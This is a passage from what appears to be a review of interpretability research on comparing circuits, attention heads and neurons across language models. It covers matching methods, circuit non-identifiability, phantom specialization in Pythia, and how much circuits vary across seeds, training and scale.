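A more automatic method gives two models the same text and pairs the components that behave most alike. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, used it to compare models of the same design trained from different seeds:

1. For each prompt, record how much attention each head pays from every position to every earlier one.
2. Compare a head in one model with a head in the other by the cosine similarity of their attention weights, which is 1 if the two patterns are the same and 0 if they don't overlap at all.
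3. Average the similarity over all the prompts.
4. Pair each head with the one in the other model that has the highest average.

The researcher doesn't have to name any roles but does have to decide where to look for matches. Bali and colleagues first allowed matches only within the same layer, which assumes that corresponding heads are at the same depth. They then searched every layer, which raised the scores slightly, as they expected, since there were more candidates. Several heads in one model can have the same best match in the other, so a high average score doesn't guarantee that the models contain the same set of heads.

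Some heads match easily because their patterns are common. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* cites a finding that between 43% and 78% of the heads in models with about a billion parameters attend mainly to the first token. Any two such heads will look similar, even if they do different things when they occasionally attend elsewhere. Attention patterns also don't show what a head writes. And if two models have different tokenizers, the same sentence can produce patterns of different sizes, so this method can't directly compare models such as Qwen and Llama.

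A best match always exists, so researchers need a baseline for how good it would be by chance. Gurnee and colleagues paired neurons by the correlation of their activity over 100 million tokens. For each neuron they then subtracted the best correlation they could obtain with random mixtures of the other model's neurons:

excess correlation = best match among neurons − best match among random mixtures

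The excess is this difference averaged over four other models. A neuron with a large excess has a specific counterpart in those models, a match that a random mixture of the same activity would not reproduce.

The Jaccard index can compare circuits in different models once their components have been matched. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026), a preprint, paired features by correlation and then counted shared edges. For modular arithmetic, the index was 0.71 between GPT-2 and Pythia and 0.82 between Llama-7B and Llama-70B. For factual questions, it was 0.54 and 0.74 for the same pairs. These figures depend on how closely two features must correlate to count as a match. A looser criterion would tend to raise the index without any change in the models.

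#### Pairing through a shared dictionary

With the joint dictionary of Thasarathan and colleagues, both circuits consist of features from the same list, so they don't need a separate matching step. However, this method favours what the models share and assumes that one list of concepts suits both. If a feature survives pruning in only one circuit, it can show that the models use a listed concept differently. The comparison can't reveal concepts that are missing from the dictionary.

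*What, Where, and How* instead uses a fixed list of concepts from the grammar of programming languages. For each concept, such as a "for" loop, it finds the neurons that are active on every prompt containing the concept. It then removes those that are also active when the keyword appears outside its usual role, for instance in a comment. The fraction that remains measures how much circuitry is specific to the concept.

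The study ranked 58 Python concepts by this fraction in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, and the rankings had a correlation of 0.64. For 57 Rust concepts, the correlation was 0.67. This comparison doesn't require matching neurons between the models. However, the rankings could agree perfectly even if the models processed every concept differently. The method therefore tests which concepts get their own circuitry, not whether the circuits are the same.

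Sun and Toneva also avoid pairing individual components. They compare the models' representations as a whole to test whether the models share an algorithm, without having to specify it.

### Which sense each view needs

Several of the views can be true together once "same" is defined. Qwen and Llama could use the same algorithm to compare numbers, as a defender of convergence would expect, but implement it with different arrangements of heads, as the family view predicts. The views conflict only when they concern the same kind of sameness. For example, the strong form of convergence requires matching structure across families, which is incompatible with the family view.

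| View | What must be the same | What may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence, strong form | Algorithm and structure, across families | Head numbers, exact depth and the strength of each component |
| Shared stock of solutions | The list of algorithms or motifs from which all models draw | Which of them a given model uses, and how it combines them |
| Family-specific circuits | Structure within each family, but not between families | Structure between families, even when function is the same |
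| Doubts about the method | Computation, in circuits extracted from one model | The edges that a search selects |

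## Whether different-looking circuits compute differently

When the components of two models' circuits don't match, the models may still compute the same way. A circuit search stops once it finds a subgraph that reproduces the behaviour well enough. If a network contains many such subgraphs, two searches of it can return different ones, and so can searches of two networks that work identically. On this sceptical view, a structural difference between a Qwen circuit and a Llama circuit proves little until someone shows that they also compute differently.

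### Counting every circuit in a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three units each, learned XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The team ran every possible circuit in that network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.

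Most circuits also had many possible interpretations. Suppose a unit's activity is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The unit computes OR if we count any activity above 0.5 as "on", but AND if we set the cutoff at 1.5. Choices like this at each unit gave the 85 circuits an average of about 536 consistent interpretations, or more than 45,000 in total.

The team also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. The usual test is an interchange intervention. Researchers run the network on two inputs, copy the activity that supposedly stores one of the algorithm's variables from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The proportion of correct predictions is called the interchange intervention accuracy. The team tried two algorithms for XOR. Both achieved perfect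 accuracy, and there were 159 ways to map them onto the network's units.

As the team widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the search covered only the sparser circuits. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, which gives some support to the argument that a language model's many tasks rule out solutions that would work for one task alone. But the effect levelled off after about four operations.

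These counts probably overstate how uncertain we should be about what a network does. A circuit passed if it could compute XOR on its own, but all the units run together in the intact network, and some of the 85 circuits may contribute little to its output. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a causal justification for every component an explanation leaves out, which might eliminate some candidates. They acknowledge that language models may behave differently from toy networks, but argue that someone would have to show why the problem disappears at larger scales. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

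### When any algorithm fits any network

An interchange test depends on a map that translates a network's activations into the algorithm's variables and back. Researchers usually use a linear map, which assumes that the network stores each variable along particular directions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without some restriction of this kind, the test tells us nothing. Any algorithm for a task then fits any network that performs it, under five assumptions:

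- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The second and third assumptions explain most of the result. If a layer's activations still identify the input, a flexible enough map can recover the input and compute the algorithm's variables from it. After the researcher swaps a variable, the map can produce activations that make the later layers give the output the algorithm predicts, in which case the map itself has carried out the algorithm.

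The theorem proves that such a map exists, but not that it can be learned from a limited set of examples. To test whether it can be learned in practice, Sutter and colleagues trained maps on the IOI task for Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or the second person named. With a flexible nonlinear map, the algorithm fitted models with random weights perfectly on held-out prompts, even though those models couldn't do the task. A linear map fitted almost perfectly only once the 410-million-parameter model was fully trained, and the map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy on the task.

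This result undermines both claims that two models differ and claims that they agree, since a flexible map could make almost any pair of models appear to share an algorithm. Linear maps avoid the problem, but they can miss information that a model stores nonlinearly. One safeguard is to repeat the test on an untrained model. If the algorithm fits that model equally well, the fit is not evidence of what training produced.

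### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Researchers can't list all the circuits in a real language model, but they can repeat a search and see how much the result changes. Bayat Makou and colleagues did this with a fixed task, changing only how common the words in the prompt were. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five words again, and the model has to continue with the target. The rule is the same for any words, and an induction head can carry it out, so there is little reason to expect a separate mechanism for rare words.

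The team sorted lowercase words into four bands by how often they occur in Pythia's training data. Each band had 703 words and the same mix of word lengths. A fifth condition, the control, drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. The team used ACDC to extract circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They ran it on three independently drawn sets of prompts for each model and condition, which produced 75 circuits.

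Based on structure alone, the circuits looked specialised. Circuits from the same band shared more edges than circuits from different bands, and the difference was statistically reliable in all five models. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words also tended to be bigger. The table gives the average overlap as a Jaccard index, and each circuit's average accuracy on its own condition and on the others.

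| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy, own condition | Accuracy, other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

Repeating the search within the same band reduced the overlap far below 1, and changing the band lowered it by at most another 0.032. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21–27% of the edges found for a band appeared in all three extractions, compared with 68–73% in Pythia-70M. Yet a circuit from one extraction did almost as well on the prompts of another extraction from the same band. Its accuracy on those prompts averaged between 99.0% and 101.7% of its accuracy on its own prompts, depending on the model.

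Circuits also lost only one to three percentage points on average when transferred between bands. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this combination "phantom specialization", because the circuits look specialised but do the same job. They attribute it to redundancy. When a model has several routes for the same information, ACDC can delete any one of them without much effect, and small differences between prompts determine which routes remain.

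### What the circuits share

To find the common mechanism, the team first kept only the edges that appeared in the circuits for all five conditions. This strict core retained 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-70M but only 14% in Pythia-1.4B. In the four larger models, adding the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the strict core and the full circuit. Looking only at the strict core of Pythia-1.4B would wrongly suggest that the circuits had little of importance in common.

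The strict core contained many of the heads one would expect to do the copying. In Pythia-1.4B, it included all 25 heads that attended from the end of the prompt to the answer, as induction heads do. In all five models, previous-token heads were also more common in the core than outside it.

Transfer efficiency, another of the team's measures, needs more caution. It is the accuracy gained on other bands by adding one band's specific edges to the core, divided by the accuracy gained on that band itself. It ranged from 81% in Pythia-70M to 97% in Pythia-1.4B. The paper defines specific edges as those found in only one condition, and reports that adding them closed the whole gap between the core and the full circuit. But it also reports that edges found in only one condition contribute almost nothing. The numbers make more sense if the test added all of a circuit's edges outside the core. Transfer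 efficiency would then mostly restate the accuracies in the table.

Some results from Pythia-1.4B fit the conclusion less well. Circuits from the two rarer bands were 92% accurate on common words, but circuits from the two more common bands were only 72% accurate on rare words, a difference that the averages in the table don't show. The full model was at least 93% accurate on every band, so the common-word circuits lacked something that helps with rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to those circuits being smaller, which seems plausible because a smaller circuit has fewer backup routes.

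In every model, circuits also had a small but statistically significant advantage on their own condition, of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. This advantage disappeared when the team set the removed activations to zero instead of replacing them with activations from a corrupted prompt. The team therefore suspects that the advantage was an artefact of the replacement method. But setting activations to zero also reduced the accuracy of the three largest models' circuits to near chance, which would have made any advantage hard to detect.

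### Swapping activations between bands

The interchange tests used the full model, so they didn't depend on the extracted circuits. The team gave the model a prompt from one band, replaced the residual stream at the last position with its value from a prompt in another band, and checked whether the model then gave the second prompt's answer. In the four larger models, this worked at least 94% of the time for every pair of bands. Swaps within a band were no more successful, and the rates differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

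These figures come from the layer where swapping worked best, which was late in every model (layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M, for example). By then the model may have already computed the answer. The test shows that the model stores its answer in the same format for rare and common words, but earlier layers could have computed it by different mechanisms.

The model's predictions did form later for rare words, 78–90% of the way through the layers, compared with 61–72% for common words. The team couldn't explain the delay. The same mechanism may need more layers to produce a clear answer for rare words, which would be a difference in processing but not a different algorithm.

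A smaller study of subject-verb agreement gave similar results. The models had to choose "is" or "are" to match a subject, despite a nearer noun that called for the other form. Circuits from different bands again differed in structure but transferred well, and edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all the accuracy. Pythia-410M was the only model whose circuits had a statistically reliable advantage on their own band, of 1.9 percentage points. Rarer words did not have bigger circuits this time, and the team did not repeat the interchange tests.

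### Edges that the test adds back

A source-level test can make a circuit look more complete than it is, because it restores edges that the search left out. An edge-level test keeps only the edges that the search selected. If a head sends its output to 50 later components and the search kept one of those connections, the source-level test restores the other 49 as well.

This makes a large difference for the strict core. In Pythia-1.4B, the core was about 12% accurate at edge level but about 97% at source level, a gap of 85 percentage points. In Pythia-70M, the gap was 22 points. A researcher using the source-level test would have concluded that the strict core was nearly complete, even though most of the accuracy came from edges the search had not selected.

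Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend edge-level tests for comparing circuits, and I see no reason to disagree when the claim is about edges. If the claim is only that certain heads are sufficient, it can be reasonable to preserve all the connections between them, but the score then doesn't validate any particular set of connections.

### Whether the method can detect a real difference

To test whether the method could detect a functional difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues built a case where they knew there was one. They trained small four-layer transformers on prompts that began with one of two cue tokens. After one cue, the model had to copy an answer from earlier in the prompt, as in the main task. After the other, it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a table it had memorised.

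Seven of the ten models learned both rules. In six of those, removing attention heads broke the copying rule but spared the memorised one, while removing MLP blocks did the opposite. The team then ran the same extraction and transfer tests on these six models, with clear results:

| Comparison | Overlap of edges | Accuracy after transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Same rule, repeated extraction | 0.789 | 99.9% |
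| Different rules | 0.211 | 57.7% |

The test scored each answer against the other rule's answer, so guessing between the two would score 50%. Circuits for one rule were therefore almost useless for the other, and the method detected the difference in all six models.

This was an easy case, because one rule relied on attention and the other on MLP blocks. Two mechanisms in a pretrained model might share many components, which would make them much harder to separate. The main experiment could also have missed small effects. The smallest own-band advantage it had an 80% chance of detecting was between 1.3 and 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

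The circuits were also too coarse to reveal some kinds of specialisation. ACDC kept or removed each edge for the whole prompt, so the circuits could not show whether two bands used the same edge at different positions. They also could not show whether two bands used different features inside the same MLP block. The results are good evidence against separate routes between components for rare and common words, but they provide little evidence about differences in positions or features.

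### Prompts that do change the circuit

Changing a sentence's structure can change the circuit more than changing its words does. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* traced a separate IOI circuit for each prompt by identifying the signals that made each attention head attend where it did. GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two clear groups, depending on whether the recipient's name came first or second. Pythia-160M's circuits formed smaller groups that mostly followed the sentence's wording.

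The two groups also differed in how GPT-2 small's name mover head 9.9 found the recipient. When the recipient came second, four earlier heads marked that name with a signal that an automated method labelled "second item in a parallel pair". That signal can't identify a recipient who comes first. For those sentences, the head relied on more general cues about sentence structure. The labels are only suggestive, because a language model wrote and judged them. The study did not test whether a circuit from one group works on the other group's prompts, so it doesn't show how much the difference affects the model's answers.

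Someone comparing families could easily mistake this variation for a difference between models. If one team studies GPT-2 on prompts that always name the recipient second, and another studies Llama on prompts that mix the order, their circuits may differ even if the models work the same way. Averaging over many prompts doesn't solve the problem, because the average may combine two mechanisms into a circuit that the model never uses as a whole.

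In arithmetic, differences in structure also coincide with differences in behaviour. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, studied how Gemma-2-2B adds two numbers of one to eight digits each (64 combinations of lengths). For each combination, Sun ranked the edges by how much removing each one changed the model's performance, then compared the rankings across combinations. The combinations fell into roughly five groups. Problems with a longer first number, for example, were in a different group from those with a longer second number.

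Swapping the lengths of the two numbers changed Gemma's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points in some cases, although a model with one general method for addition should do equally well whichever number comes first. This gap makes it more likely that the groups reflect real differences in how the model adds. The larger Pythia models showed no comparable gap and copied rare and common words almost equally well. The evidence from Gemma is still only correlational, because Sun did not test circuits from one group on problems from another. The edge scores may also differ partly because the model fails more often on some problems.

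### Components that every task needs

Similarity between circuits can be as misleading as difference. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested whether circuits are consistent, meaning the same components recur across examples of a task, and whether they are specific to that task. It covered six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions, in five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. For each example, the researchers used a gradient-based method to select the 10% of components that mattered most. They defined the task's circuit as the components selected in at least half of the examples.

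The circuits were consistent. In the median case, 89% of the components selected for an example belonged to the task's circuit. But the circuits were hardly specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With a second search method, the difference was 5.4 points.

Circuits made of individual MLP neurons, by contrast, were specific to their task but varied from one example to the next. Removing a task's own neurons did 27 to 29 points more damage than removing another task's, but only about 4% of the neurons selected for an example belonged to the task's circuit. The researchers found a similar pattern with sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B, though they tested only that model. Researchers may therefore have to choose between circuits that are stable across examples and circuits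 that are specific to a task.

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the beginning-of-text token. Components like these are probably necessary for almost anything the model does. If the IOI circuits of Llama and Gemma both contain them, we learn little from the overlap about how either model identifies the recipient.

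As a control, researchers could compare Llama's IOI circuit with Gemma's addition circuit as well as with Gemma's IOI circuit. If Llama's circuit overlaps about equally with both, the shared components are likely to be general-purpose.

The search method also has to be the same for both models. Within a single model, the circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped less (average Jaccard index 0.23) than the circuits that one method found for two different tasks (0.56). Differences between one team's Qwen circuit and another team's Llama circuit could therefore come more from the teams' methods than from the models.

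### A standard for comparing families

These results suggest that a structural difference between families should count as a difference in mechanism only if it is larger than the variation between repeated extractions from each model, using the same method and types of prompt. For example, an overlap of 0.4 between two models needs an explanation if repeated extractions from one of them overlap by 0.8 on average. But repeated extractions from Pythia-1.4B overlapped by only 0.385 on average, so an overlap of 0.37 with another model would not need one. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend extracting a circuit at least three times and keeping the edges that appear in most of the extractions. The difference between families should also be larger than the variation between training runs, since two models can differ for reasons other than their family.

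Second, the difference should have functional consequences. Within one model, researchers can test this by running a circuit from one condition on another condition's prompts. They can't do this between Qwen and Llama, because an edge in one model has no direct equivalent in the other. Instead, they need an intervention or a prompt for which the two proposed mechanisms would produce different results.

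If Qwen finishes comparing two numbers at the position of the second number, while Llama finishes only at the end of the prompt, then overwriting the result at the second number should change Qwen's answer but not Llama's. If the intervention affects both models in the same way, the apparent difference may come from the circuit search. Bhardia and colleagues' study of Qwen, Llama and Gemma did not include repeated extractions of this kind or a test to separate the proposed mechanisms, so the structural difference it reports does not yet meet either condition.

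Failing to meet these conditions would not show that the families agree. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared circuits within each Pythia model, where there is strong reason to expect a shared mechanism because the same weights process rare and common words. That reason doesn't apply to Qwen and Llama, which learned their weights separately. The toy networks that learned modular addition with different input geometries show that separate training can produce real differences.

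Because of non-identifiability, similar-looking circuits don't establish a shared mechanism either. If many circuits describe one network equally well, two networks with different mechanisms might yield circuits that look alike, especially if those circuits consist mostly of general-purpose components. To show that two families share a mechanism, researchers would need the same kind of evidence as they would to show a difference, namely predictions about how both models respond to new interventions. Some of these predictions would have to be ones that fail if the mechanisms are different.

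## How much circuits vary within one family

A difference between a Qwen circuit and a Llama circuit is evidence about families only if it is larger than the differences between models within one family. The most closely related models differ only in their random seed. Checkpoints, which are snapshots of one model at different points in training, are the next closest, followed by models of different sizes trained on the same text. Most developers release only one seed of each model, so the evidence comes mainly from small models that researchers trained themselves and from open suites such as Pythia.

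### Attention heads across seeds

Bali and colleagues trained 1,210 small transformers to find out whether two runs with the same design and data produce the same attention heads. The models covered 26 setups. Twenty-four of these differed in the number of layers (2, 4 or 8), the number of heads per layer (8 or 16), whether the model had MLP blocks, and which of two optimisers it used. The team trained each of these 24 setups with 50 seeds on 2 billion tokens. The other two setups copied GPT-2 small, with five seeds each and 9 billion tokens.

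In each setup, the team chose one model as the reference and used 100 prompts to match its heads with those of the other seeds by attention pattern. At first, they matched heads only within the same layer. A head's stability is its similarity to its best match in each of the other seeds, averaged over those seeds.

In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer, fell to about 0.70 in the fifth, and rose again in the later layers. The least stable layer in the 8- and 12-layer models was generally 40–80% of the way through. Some of the best-known circuits depend on heads in this region, such as GPT-2 small's greater-than circuit, which uses heads in layers 5 to 9 of 12. When heads could be matched with heads in any layer, most still matched one at the same depth, but the best match for a middle-layer head was often in a neighbouring layer.

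This dip is hard to interpret because heads in the middle layers are also the least similar to one another. Close matches are easier to find in the early and late layers, where more heads resemble each other. A score of 0.70 in a middle layer may therefore reflect a more specific match than a score of 1.0 in the first layer.

Stability also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. Part of this drop may come from the measure itself. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention pattern is the same in every head, and this guaranteed match raises measured stability more in short prompts.

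Half of the setups used the Adam optimiser, and the other half used AdamW, which also shrinks the weights slightly at every step. AdamW made heads clearly more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models with MLP blocks and in all the models without MLP blocks, but had little effect in shallow models with MLP blocks. It left the models' prediction error almost unchanged.

Bali and colleagues tried AdamW because layers with larger query weights tended to have less stable heads. The correlation between query weight size and head stability was negative in all 18 setups with more than two layers, though it ranged from −0.03 to −0.96. If weight decay affects how much seeds differ, a baseline from one family may not apply to another family trained differently.

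The team found no evidence that only unimportant heads vary. They switched off each head in turn and measured how much worse the model predicted text. In later layers, the less stable heads tended to matter more than the others in their layer, but this evidence is weak because the correlations were small and noisy.

The residual stream was more similar across seeds than the heads that write to it. The team measured this similarity using centered kernel alignment, which tests whether inputs that one model represents similarly are also represented similarly in the other. This score is on a different scale from the one for heads, so the size of the gap between them means little. Still, a stable residual stream would help explain how models with different heads give similar outputs.

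Outputs may also converge. *Universality of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity*, a 2026 conference talk, compared versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model that differed only in seed, data order or data subset. Their output distributions differed but became more similar during training. This result concerns behaviour, so it doesn't show that the models' circuits converged.

### When and where previous-token heads form

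Bali and colleagues compared finished models, while Trott studied how previous-token heads, which carry out the first step of induction, develop during training. He used Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with nine seeds of each size, for a total of 36 models. At 16 checkpoints, he ran each model on ten English stories, measured how much attention each head paid to the previous token, and recorded the highest score in the model.

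In all four sizes, this score began to rise sharply at around 1,000 training steps, after about 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all 36 models, with the training step as its only input, explained 95% of the variance. The trajectories of same-size models trained from different seeds had an average correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for models of different sizes. In larger models, the heads formed slightly earlier and reached higher scores.

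These figures make the timing look more precise than it is. Only five of the 16 checkpoints came after step 512, so the data can't distinguish models whose heads formed a few hundred steps apart. Two curves that stay flat, rise once and then level off will also correlate strongly even if they differ in detail.

Trott also mapped the 36 models by how similar their trajectories were, then divided each size's average distance from the other sizes by the spread among its own seeds. The ratio was 11.4 for the 14M models, 3.4 for 70M, 2.4 for 160M and 4.0 for 410M. Changing the size therefore changed the trajectory more than changing the seed did, even for such a simple head.

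The heads' positions were less consistent. In Pythia-14M, they formed in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Across model sizes, there was only some evidence of a peak in the middle layers. When Trott repeated the analysis with a different measure of attention, the position results changed, while the timing results stayed much the same.

The study also measured only where heads attend, not what they output, so it shows that an attention pattern recurs on a similar schedule, but not that the heads perform the same function.

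### Individual neurons

Neurons vary much more between seeds than one might expect from heads' attention patterns. Gurnee and colleagues compared five seeds of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium, and repeated the analysis on Pythia-160M. They called a neuron universal if its correlation with its best matches in the other seeds exceeded a random baseline by more than 0.5. Only 4.16% of neurons in GPT-2 small and about 1.3% in both GPT-2 medium and Pythia-160M met this threshold.

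Larger models may have fewer universal neurons, which is one explanation the team considers for GPT-2 small's higher share. But Pythia-160M is about the size of GPT-2 small and has a share similar to GPT-2 medium's, so size is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

A neuron with a close counterpart in one seed usually had one in all the others. For the universal neurons in GPT-2 medium, the correlations with the best- and worst-matching seeds differed by only 0.105 on average. Many of these neurons were easy to interpret. The most common kind responds to a particular word or part of a word and appears mostly in the first two layers. Others respond to a letter of the alphabet, the previous token, a grammatical feature such as negation, or a topic such as Canada.

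Models trained from different seeds can have features in common even when few of their neurons are universal, because they may divide the same features among their neurons differently. When Wang, Ge and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to separate the features in two Pythia seeds, the best correlation between a feature in one seed and any feature in the other averaged 0.725.

The kinds of neurons found at each depth were also similar across models. Gurnee and colleagues used the output weights to find which tokens each neuron makes more or less likely. From about halfway through GPT-2 medium, a growing share of neurons raised the logits of a set of related tokens, such as years. Near the end, neurons that lower the logits of such a set became much more common. The pattern held in all five seeds and largely held in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Models can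 therefore have similar populations of neurons even if few individual neurons match.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) followed five seeds of GPT-2 small through training. The table gives the share of neurons that counted as universal at each checkpoint under three thresholds for excess correlation.

| Checkpoint | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
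| 100,000 steps | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 steps | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 steps | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

The share of universal neurons grew slowly, and the choice of threshold affected it far more than another 200,000 steps of training did. A claim that "5% of neurons are universal" therefore depends heavily on the threshold. Most universal neurons had already formed by the first checkpoint, a quarter of the way through training, so the study doesn't show exactly when they formed.

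More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The figure was above 90% in the last two layers, while neurons in the early-middle layers changed more often.

Nandan and colleagues also set the universal neurons' outputs to zero, which changed the model's predictions substantially. The effect was largest in the first layer. They report that removing non-universal neurons had little effect, and conclude that the universal neurons are core parts of what the model has learned.

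The paper describes the comparison group as all the non-universal neurons, which would be about 95% of the model's neurons. It is hard to believe that removing so many would have so little effect, so the group was probably smaller. Without knowing its size, we can't tell how much more a universal neuron matters than a non-universal one.

### Training time and model size

The studies of seeds compared heads or neurons, not whole circuits. For circuits, the main evidence within a family is older. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters through 300 billion tokens of training. They studied four tasks:

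- **IOI**, with 70 prompts.
- **Greater-than**, with 200 prompts.
- **Subject-verb agreement**, with 200 prompts such as "The keys on the cabinet".
- **Gendered pronouns**, with 70 prompts such as "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't", after which models prefer "he".

At each checkpoint, the team scored every edge with a gradient-based method. They then looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance and used no more than 5% of the edges.

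Models of different sizes learned each task after training on a similar amount of text. Beyond a certain size, extra parameters no longer made learning faster. On IOI, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned at about the same rate as Pythia-160M.

The heads these tasks depend on formed at about the time performance improved. Most models had induction heads soon after 2 billion training tokens, and name mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion. Tigges and colleagues suggest that how quickly these heads can form may limit how quickly even a large model learns the task.

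#### Heads that change jobs

The same heads did not keep these roles for the rest of training. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. The model's main successor head, 5.9, lost its successor behaviour towards the end of training, just as head 11.0 began to show more of it. The model's performance on the tasks remained stable throughout.

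To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, the team focused on IOI. They worked out Pythia-160M's circuit at the end of training and found three steps:

1. Induction heads detect the repeated name. Larger Pythia models also use duplicate-token heads for this, but Pythia-160M does not.
2. S-inhibition heads pass this information to the name movers.
3. Name movers copy the other name into the output, while copy-suppression heads lower the logit of the repeated name.

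They then measured how much each step contributed at earlier checkpoints. For the second step, for example, they disrupted what the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers, and compared the effect with that of disrupting everything that could influence the name movers:

contribution = effect of disrupting the expected heads / effect of disrupting all possible senders

A contribution of 100% would mean the expected heads account for the whole effect. The name movers and copy-suppression heads scored above 70%, and the other steps generally scored above 50%. Once the circuit formed, no score changed dramatically when heads changed roles. The scores were also high in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters.

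The algorithm therefore stayed the same in the sense that the same kinds of heads passed the same kinds of information in the same order. But a score of 50% means that other components account for half of the effect, and these could change without affecting the result. The test also covers only the steps that the team identified at the end of training, so it could miss an additional mechanism.

One difference between the Pythia and GPT-2 small circuits is that copy-suppression heads have opposite effects on the task. In GPT-2 small, these heads are the negative name movers, and they reduce the model's preference for the right answer. In Pythia, they increase it. By the time they act, the model already gives both names high scores, and they lower the score of the name that occurs more often, which is the wrong answer.

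#### Changes in the graph

The set of components in a circuit also changed during training. Tigges and colleagues compared each checkpoint's components with those at earlier checkpoints and found that circuits in larger models were generally more stable. The gendered-pronoun circuit still changed significantly late in training.

Larger models also tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the number of components in the circuit ranged from 0.6 on the gendered-pronoun task to 0.9 on the greater-than task. Two models can therefore carry out the same three steps on IOI with circuits of quite different sizes.

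### What later studies confirm and qualify

Tigges and colleagues had only one seed per model size, so they couldn't tell which results would recur in another training run. Trott's 36 models support the result about timing. Previous-token heads formed after about 2 billion tokens in every size he tested, which fits with induction heads appearing soon afterwards. The matching schedule across sizes was therefore not a chance result of the seeds Tigges and colleagues used.

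Yin and Steinhardt later found further evidence that heads change roles, as many function-vector heads had begun as induction heads. But they also found that induction heads matter less for in-context learning as models grow, so small models are a less reliable guide to large ones than the IOI results suggest. Tigges and colleagues had warned that their own conclusions might not hold for harder tasks that allow a wider range of algorithms.

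The changes in the graph are more doubtful. Bayat Makou and colleagues later showed that repeated searches of one fully trained Pythia model can find quite different edges, so some of the apparent change between two checkpoints may come from the search.

The results also depend on the search method. Tigges and colleagues used EAP-IG. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared it with another method, RelP, and found that the two methods' scores for components on the same example had an average correlation of only 0.36. With RelP, different heads might have seemed to enter and leave the Pythia circuits.

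*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* also reports that circuits become consistent across examples early in training and then grow less consistent. Tigges and colleagues extracted one circuit per checkpoint from a whole set of examples. That circuit could look stable across checkpoints even if the components the model used came to vary more from example to example.

### A baseline for comparing families

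Within a family, the best-supported similarities are the roles components play and when they form. Their exact positions are less consistent. Corresponding heads may be in neighbouring layers, and a role can move to another head during training. Individual neurons rarely have close counterparts in a model trained from another seed. The number-comparison results from Qwen fit this pattern, since the top heads were at similar depths but connection strengths varied more than twentyfold.

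Given these results, if a Llama head acts one layer later than its Gemma counterpart, or if only 2% of the two models' neurons match, the models may differ no more than two copies of one model trained from different seeds. A role that is present in every model of one family and absent from another would be stronger evidence of a difference between families, as would a role that consistently has opposite effects in the two families, as copy suppression seems to in Pythia and GPT-2 small.

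The point in training at which a head develops may be a poor basis for comparing families, because all Pythia models learned from the same dataset. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models learn the most frequently useful skills first. If so, two models with different training data could develop the same head at different times.

A proper baseline would compare seeds and families with the same measure, but none of the studies described here did this for circuits. Gurnee and colleagues used one method to match neurons across seeds in both GPT-2 and Pythia, without matching them between the two families. Their results on the overall arrangement of neurons cover both families but reveal little about particular circuits. Bali and colleagues trained only GPT-style models. Trott studied only Pythia, as did Tigges and colleagues.

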